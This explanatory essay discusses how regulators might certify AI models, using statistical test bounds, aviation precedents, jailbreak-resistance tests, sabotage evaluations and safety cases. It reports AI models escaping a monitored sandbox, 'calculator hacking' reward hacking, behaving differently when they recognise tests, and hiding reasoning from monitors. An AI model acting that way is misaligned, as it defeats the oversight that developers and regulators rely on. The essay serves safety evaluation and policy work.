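A certification basis for an AI model would need requirements that can be tested, as a flight with an engine out tests whether an airliner meets its climb requirement. Each would need a limit, a way to measure the result and some idea of how often the measurement is wrong. *Certified Safe* counts this among the hardest parts of its scheme, and existing rules offer little help with setting the limits. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that developers are expected to deal with risk under the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none of the three gives a number for acceptable risk.

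### What a clean test proves

Suppose Larkspur runs n test conversations with its assistant and finds no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred conversations without a dangerous answer therefore support a claim that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 percent, and a claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million such conversations. If one dangerous answer turns up, Larkspur needs about 4.7 million conversations to support the second claim. Even that limit is not very strict for a popular product, since an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day could still give 100 dangerous answers daily.

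AI developers can test on this scale. If a conversation takes a minute and Larkspur runs 1,000 copies of the model at once, three million conversations take 50 hours. Grading the answers is harder because people cannot read them all, so another model has to do it. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, Larkspur needs 3.75 million clean conversations to support the same claim. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, staff have several hundred false alarms to check.

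The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Larkspur could reach three million trials by writing 3,000 scenarios and rewording each one a thousand times. But if the model nearly always responds the same way to different wordings of a scenario, those trials are equivalent to only about 3,000 independent ones and support a claim of one in a thousand.

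### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation ran into this problem with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli in the early 1990s, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

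Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written backup programs, because no feasible experiment can show that such programs fail independently at such low rates. The same objection applies to using a second AI model to monitor the first, since models that learned from similar data may miss the same things.

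Butler and Finelli quote Bev Littlewood, a researcher in software reliability, who wrote that even if a system were this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the point with a rule of thumb. If a system has run for a time t without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for a further time s is roughly

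t / (t + s).

After a clean year, the chance of another is only about even. To be 99 percent sure of a million clean conversations in service, Larkspur would need 99 million clean conversations beforehand.

Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's average wait falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this case than an autopilot is, because its developer can run many conversations at once. An agent that works alone for eight hours at a time is not closer, because three million such tasks on 1,000 copies would take 2.7 years.

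Testing is weakest for the rarest and worst failures. Aviation makes up for this by tracing code to requirements, but engineers cannot trace a learned model's weights in the same way. AI regulators would therefore have to rely on testing more heavily than aviation regulators do.

### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl want to base a certificate on such testing. In their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, ε. They want the authority to make this value judgement openly. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to measure whether the system stays within the limit.

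RoMA starts with one input that a network has classified correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare, and for each copy records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. The system passes if that bound is no higher than δ.

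The idea is attractive because a tester needs no access to the model's weights, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published limits after an update. There is also some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. On small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, they came within 1 percent of the exact answers in under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours.

But an error of up to 1 percent says little about whether a method can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, which is the limit Levy and Perl choose for their main example, an automatic braking system. The example describes the steps and reports no measurements. It would also need an impossible number of photographs. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so even if every photograph gave a perfect result, keeping the margin within 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence would take

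n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs.

At a million photographs a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The target in the example is also set per hour of driving, while the test gives a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

The method could still certify looser limits for narrow systems such as image classifiers. It suits language models less well because their scores often do not follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and situations outside the tested range, two of the main concerns with general-purpose models.

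### Help with biological weapons

One possible requirement is that a model must not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers already use thresholds like this. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. The threshold is in words, so reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

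Knowledge tests cost little to run, but they no longer distinguish well between models. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had already found in 2025 that models' knowledge of biology and chemistry was well beyond PhD level. Knowing facts is also different from being able to make something in a laboratory.

A trial with human volunteers is closer to the real concern. One group attempts a safe substitute task with the model's help and another without it. If each group had 50 people, and 20 percent succeeded with the model compared with 10 percent without, the 95 percent range for the difference would run from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The model might slightly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than triple it. Larger groups would narrow the range, but each volunteer may need weeks of laboratory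 time, and the result would still depend on how well the substitute task represents making a weapon.

### Resistance to misuse prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A regulator could easily write a rule that a model must have no universal jailbreak, but every model would probably fail it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. However, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement.

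Counting refusals would give a misleading answer here. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 percent of cases. Even if only one phrasing in a million worked, attackers would search for it and share it, and the failure rate for everyone who used it could be close to 100 percent. A million ordinary prompts without a failure would be almost no evidence about that rate.

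Expert effort is a better measure. A requirement could be that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. If ten independent teams all failed, another equally skilled team could still have up to a 26 percent chance of finding one in that time, at 95 percent confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After release, far more than ten people will try, some for much longer than 40 hours. The test is useful for comparing models and setting a minimum standard, but it cannot show that a safeguard will hold. A certificate would also have to require the developer to watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly.

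### Sabotage by the model

To assess the risk that a model will commit sabotage, a regulator would need to know whether it can do serious damage unnoticed and whether it is inclined to try. The UK AI Security Institute tests for the ability by telling models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watches their actions but not their written reasoning. According to ifeng Tech's report on the December 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

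The figure leaves out the 64 percent of the model's runs in which it refused. The institute also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This is a usable test of ability. A regulator could require that a particular monitor catch, say, 99 percent of attempts in a specified sandbox, and retest each new model. A pass would apply only to that monitor and sandbox.

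A model's inclination to sabotage is much harder to test, because serious sabotage should be rare. If Larkspur puts its research model through 1,000 tempting situations and it never misbehaves, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 0.3 percent. If Larkspur's staff give the model 100,000 comparable tasks a day, that bound allows up to 300 acts of sabotage daily. The model may also behave well because it detects that the situations are tests.

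### Tests drawn from real use

Evaluators can make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

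Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecasts and real rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For types of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, apparently because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones.

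A regulator could allow for such errors with a safety margin. If the limit were 10 cases per 100,000 and forecasts might be 20 times too low, the developer would have to show a rate below 0.5 per 100,000, which would take about 600,000 replies with no cases. Such a test is feasible and is probably the closest available equivalent to an engine-out climb test for a language model.

The method works best for common faults. The team set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000, so the method could easily miss an attempt to make a weapon that occurs once in ten million conversations. A regulator would also need the developer's conversation data, which OpenAI notes outside evaluators generally cannot get because the conversations are private. Public collections of conversations can be used instead, but the forecasts are weaker.

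### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

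Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks in real use, but recognises 80 percent of tests and never does it in those. Evaluators would measure a rate of one in 5,000. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since obvious tests may also have been easier. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, comes closer to showing a cause. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when an added line described the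 task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. A regulator therefore can't correct for models recognising tests by assuming that real behaviour is always worse, and would do better to use tests that resemble real work. OpenAI's simulated deployments did this well, since models suspected a test about as rarely in them as in real traffic.

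### Safety cases in place of fixed limits

Instead of relying only on a pass mark, a regulator could ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Larkspur's case for its research model might claim that the model cannot reach the most important systems, that monitors would catch a harmful action elsewhere, and that staff could undo the damage in time. Each claim would have its own evidence, and no single test would have to establish a tiny failure rate. Aviation similarly combines backup systems with data on each component to support its one-in-a-billion target.

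A safety case must also remain valid throughout a system's life. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, requires this and sets out when a change of circumstances calls for a new review, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026). This requirement is especially important for AI because many AI safety cases depend on monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

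One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to ifeng Tech, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The earlier models the institute tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

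In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A regulator could make approval lapse when a new model exceeds a stated limit on what it can do without written reasoning. The developer would then need to show that the model is safe in another way, such as by tightening restrictions on its access.

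The larger weakness of safety cases is that the company writes an argument for the conclusion it wants, so reviewers have to notice what is missing as well as check what is there. METR found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which suggests that capable outsiders can do this if they see the unpublished evidence. Using safety cases therefore makes skilled reviewers more necessary, although it reduces the need for agreed numbers.

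### Starting with a short list

With special conditions, a regulator could begin before anyone has a complete list of requirements, adopting a few general ones and adding others when a model has a new ability. It could also set a limit by comparison, as the FAA did for the A380's second deck, and require that a new model give no more help with a dangerous task than a model already on sale. Running the same test on both models would cancel out some of the test's errors, but not any that arise because the newer model is better at recognising the test. The comparison also depends on the older model being safe. Decades of service had shown that existing airliners were safe, but no AI model has a comparable record.

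Other safety rules also began with gaps, and regulators filled many of them after people had died. Congress changed the rules after the 737 MAX crashes, for example, and *Certified Safe* describes a similar case from medicine. In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company had tested what was easy to measure and missed the property that mattered. An AI model could pass a long list of benchmarks that have the same flaw.

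Learning from accidents is acceptable only if the first accident is small, and a pandemic caused by an engineered virus would not be. Regulators would have to write requirements from smaller incidents instead. For example, after calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1, OpenAI could define it, write a grader for it and measure its rate in later models. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could lead to a rule that agents under evaluation must have no route to outside systems, which an inspector can check by trying to find one. For dangers that have not yet caused any incident, a regulator would have only the developer's safety case and its own judgement of whether that case is sound.
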